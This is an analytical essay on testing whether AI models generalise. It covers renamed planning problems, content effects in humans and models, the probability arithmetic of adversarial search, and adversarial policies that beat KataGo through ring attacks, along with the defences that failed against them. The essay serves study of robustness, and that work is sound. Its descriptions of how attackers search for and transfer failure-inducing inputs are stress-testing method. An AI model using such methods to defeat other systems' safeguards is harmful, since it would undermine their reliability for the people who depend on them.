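In tests like these, the researchers know exactly what the model has seen, so they can tell whether it extended a rule to new cases. Outsiders rarely know what a large language model has seen. A perturbation test instead compares two versions of the same problem. In planning, the prompt states all the rules, so missing training data is a weaker explanation for failure. The scores also differ in meaning, because SCAN averages over all the held-out commands, while an attacker reports the most damaging variant found.

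The two kinds of test overlap. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) tests the ability to combine known parts in five ways. One test checks whether a model recombines familiar parts correctly, and another checks whether its output stays the same when a synonym replaces a word.

### From failure to shallow learning

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues, who created PlanBench, drew the best-known conclusion from failures on renamed planning problems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

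1. Renaming the actions and objects leaves the problem's logic unchanged.
2. A system that plans by applying the rules would therefore do equally well after renaming.
3. Language models do far worse after renaming.
4. Their success with ordinary names must therefore come mostly from something other than applying the rules.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati used the term "approximate retrieval" for what a language model does when asked for a plan. The model produces text resembling plans in its training data, and some of these plans happen to work.

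The first step is a mathematical fact, and validators and classical planners leave little doubt about the third. The second step is weaker, because a system can apply rules and still misread or miscopy an unfamiliar name. How much of a drop this could explain depends on the length of the plan. Suppose renaming adds a chance *e* of a slip at each step, and one slip ruins the plan. Then the share of successes that survive over *n* steps is

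(1 − *e*)ⁿ

GPT-4 went from 210 solved problems to one when the names became misleading. To explain that drop, the extra error rate per step, *e*, would have to be about 49% for eight-step plans and 28% for 16-step plans, the longest that these problems require. A model that gets so many steps wrong because of the names is hardly applying the rules. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the competition set, where plans can be far longer. In a 100-step plan, an average of one extra error every 190 steps would be enough to cause that loss. A large drop on short plans is therefore much better evidence of shallow learning than a large drop on long ones.

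#### Newer models lose less

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer tasks with random names. If GPT-4's collapse showed that it depended on familiar names, this result shows that Gemini mostly doesn't. Corrêa and colleagues also found that Gemini's written reasoning about Blocksworld often used a general method. It put every block on the table and then built the goal towers, which works for any number of blocks and any names. GPT-5 produced one valid 1,729-step plan for a newly generated lift problem, which retrieval alone is unlikely to explain.

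But these were new tasks in known domains, and a model could have learned a good method for each domain without learning to plan in general. A domain invented after the model's training would be a better test. Gemini also fell short on the lift problems, solving 36 of the 45 with ordinary names and 35 with random ones, while all three classical planners solved every one. The names made almost no difference there, so something else must have limited Gemini, possibly the length of the plans, since length also caused the networks in SCAN to fail.

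The reply therefore works against the claim that language models can only retrieve plans, though it leaves open how Gemini would handle optimised names.

#### People also struggle with unfamiliar content

Human reasoning depends on content too. In a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, but most people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is about the ages of people who drink beer, although the logic is the same.

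Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people and language models on this puzzle and two other kinds of logic problem. People and models both tended to do better when the content supported the logical answer. This counts against step 2 of the argument, because if sensitivity to content proved that a system doesn't reason, it would also prove that people don't reason.

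How far this excuses the models' failures depends on how large the effect is in people, which nobody has measured for these planning problems. A person could write out a glossary, and their performance would probably drop far less than GPT-4's did, but that is a guess. Similar errors can also have different causes. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the human pattern of errors without the process that causes it in people.

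The comparison also covers only changes that confuse people, so it offers no excuse for a robot that takes "staove" to mean a plate.

#### Ability that a model doesn't always use

Linguists distinguish between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). Similarly, a person who knows how to add can still get a sum wrong. Obadinma and Zhu offer evidence of a similar gap in planners. Models that failed on a renamed grid task could often work out what the names meant and then solve it.

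They also compared R1's internal vectors for the original and renamed descriptions. The difference was fairly stable through the middle layers but became large and erratic near the output. They suggest that the model may understand both versions similarly but reason unstably when making its final decisions. However, the last layers also prepare the next word, and the two versions use different words, so some divergence there would be normal even in a model that planned perfectly.

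This reply can be used to excuse any failure. To be testable, it has to predict what kind of help will restore the model's performance, and that help must not supply the missing rule. Asking the model to translate the names itself meets this condition, but telling it which precondition it violated does not, because that gives it part of the answer. Even with such feedback, results in Blocks World were mixed.

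An ability that appears only with help is of little use to someone who takes the model's first answer. It still matters a great deal for the claim about learning, because a model that can solve the problem after translating it has learned more than a set of familiar plans.

### What a search can find

Suppose a model fails on each variant of a problem with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attacker who tries *n* variants finds at least one failure with probability

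1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 500, this is 99.3%. The table shows how quickly the chance grows.

| Failure rate per variant | After 20 variants | After 500 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.9% |

A model that handles 99% of variants correctly can still fail on 99% of problems under attack, because an attacker can search many variants of each problem and needs only one that fails. A failure found this way shows that a weak point exists, but not that weak points are common. An ordinary user who picks one wording will rarely hit one.

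The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real failures cluster, as they did across reworded instructions. In the extreme case, the model always fails on 1% of the problems and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is still 1%, but 500 tries per problem find failures in only 1% of problems. An average failure rate of 1% can therefore occur with an attack success rate anywhere from 1% to about 99%, so neither figure can replace the other.

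A search that finds no failures is informative too. If 500 randomly chosen variants all succeed, the failure rate is probably below 0.6%, since a higher rate would produce 500 successes less than 5% of the time. That limit applies to random variants, so a guided search might still find a rare one that fails every time.

### Failures that carry over

A variant picked from 500 may look harmful only by luck, and testing it on new problems is a good way to find out. Suppose the model fails on 1% of problems whatever the wording. The chance of five or more failures on 50 new problems is then about one in 7,000. The size of the original search doesn't affect this calculation, because the new problems played no part in choosing the variant. But if the tester tries all 500 variants on the new problems and reports only the worst, luck becomes a plausible explanation again.

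The sets of names in Obadinma and Zhu's study pass a test of this kind. The researchers tested each of the 50 sets on five randomly generated problems, so a set could not succeed through one lucky problem. But problems that share a set of names are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 250.

Their names also caused failures in models that had supplied no rewards during training. Failures that transfer between models are unlikely to come from a quirk of one model and suggest a shared cause, such as similar training data or methods. The names could also be confusing to any reader, which transfer between models can't rule out. An attack that doesn't transfer may still have found a real weakness specific to its target.

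### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best Go programs have been stronger than any person for years, and they train against opponents that always play to win. If skill alone removed weaknesses, we would expect it to have removed them from these programs.

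Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The attacker made only legal moves. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights.

Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and it needed 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo. Because the win depended on a detail of the scoring, they then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack.

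The second attacker exploits a deeper problem, which is that KataGo doesn't detect in time when a large ring of its stones is in danger. The attacker gets KataGo to form such a ring and then captures the whole ring. It won 95.7% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move.

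The attacker loses to amateurs at Go, so it wins only by exploiting a specific gap in its opponent's play. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help. The trick also works on other programs, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

#### Closing the gap

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against the defended systems. In one, KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training games. In another, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other.

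| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |

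The attacker in the third row used less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The third defence replaced KataGo's network design with a vision transformer, and that program also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the training method is the cause. A program that only plays against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

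After nine rounds, when the defender could look ahead, it beat all the earlier attackers almost every time, yet new versions of the ring still defeated it. People find the differences between these rings subtle and defend against all of them about equally easily. Despite many training examples, the program had learned to handle the rings it trained on but not the general rule. This is stronger evidence about generalisation than the first defeat, because it shows how little the correction helped against new rings.

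These appear to be the latest measured attacks, and news from 2026 adds only a little. The Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) describes a July match in which the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. He started with a two-stone advantage and won the deciding game by playing solidly and avoiding fights. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in an August livestream that people could beat top programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving them a nine-stone advantage. His remark is not a measured result, so it remains unclear how well the 2026 version of KataGo resists a newly trained attacker.

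The best human player thus needed a head start to win by ordinary means, while an attacker weaker than an amateur had beaten an earlier version of KataGo without one. KataGo plays superbly in the positions that normal games produce and badly in a kind that they rarely produce, so it would be odd to call its skill shallow because of that defeat. A planner that fails under optimised names could likewise plan well under ordinary ones, so the failure alone doesn't show that its other successes came from retrieval.

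### Controls and what they permit

Whether a failure under attack says anything about generalisation depends on which other explanations the study can exclude.

| Control | What it lets a reader infer |
|---|---|
| Check that the altered problem is solvable and record its correct answer | The model made an error, and the task wasn't impossible or different |
| Make random changes of the same size and kind | The damage comes from the choice of change, and not from any change of that size |
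| Run the original and altered versions several times each | The change raises the failure rate, and the failure wasn't an ordinary slip |
| Give people the same versions, with comparable time and tools | The weakness belongs to the model, and the altered problem isn't simply harder for everyone |
| Report how many variants and model runs the search used | How hard the failure was to find, and how the attack compares with others |
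| Attack current models directly | The weakness exists in systems now in use, and not only in older ones |

The random changes and repeated runs are most useful when every condition gets the same number of attempts. Suppose a tester allows 20 attempts per problem, and the model fails at least once on 15% of problems with the original text, 25% with random edits and 60% with a guided search. Chance accounts for 15 points, editing the text at all for another 10, and the search for the remaining 35. A study that reported only the 60% would make the attack look much more effective than it was, and CatAttack's reported 35% has the same problem.

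Attacking a current model means searching again for inputs that break it. Replaying names or sentences that broke an older model tests only whether they also break the new one. If the new model passes, its developers may have fixed the general weakness, or it may just have different weak points, as the defended versions of KataGo did.

Jia and Liang's 2017 reading comprehension experiment still meets nearly all the requirements listed. Studies of planners and robots now have better ways to verify the correct answer, but they seldom include a human baseline, as Jia and Liang's did. Without one, they can show that a model fails on a solvable problem, but not that a person would handle the altered version better than the model.
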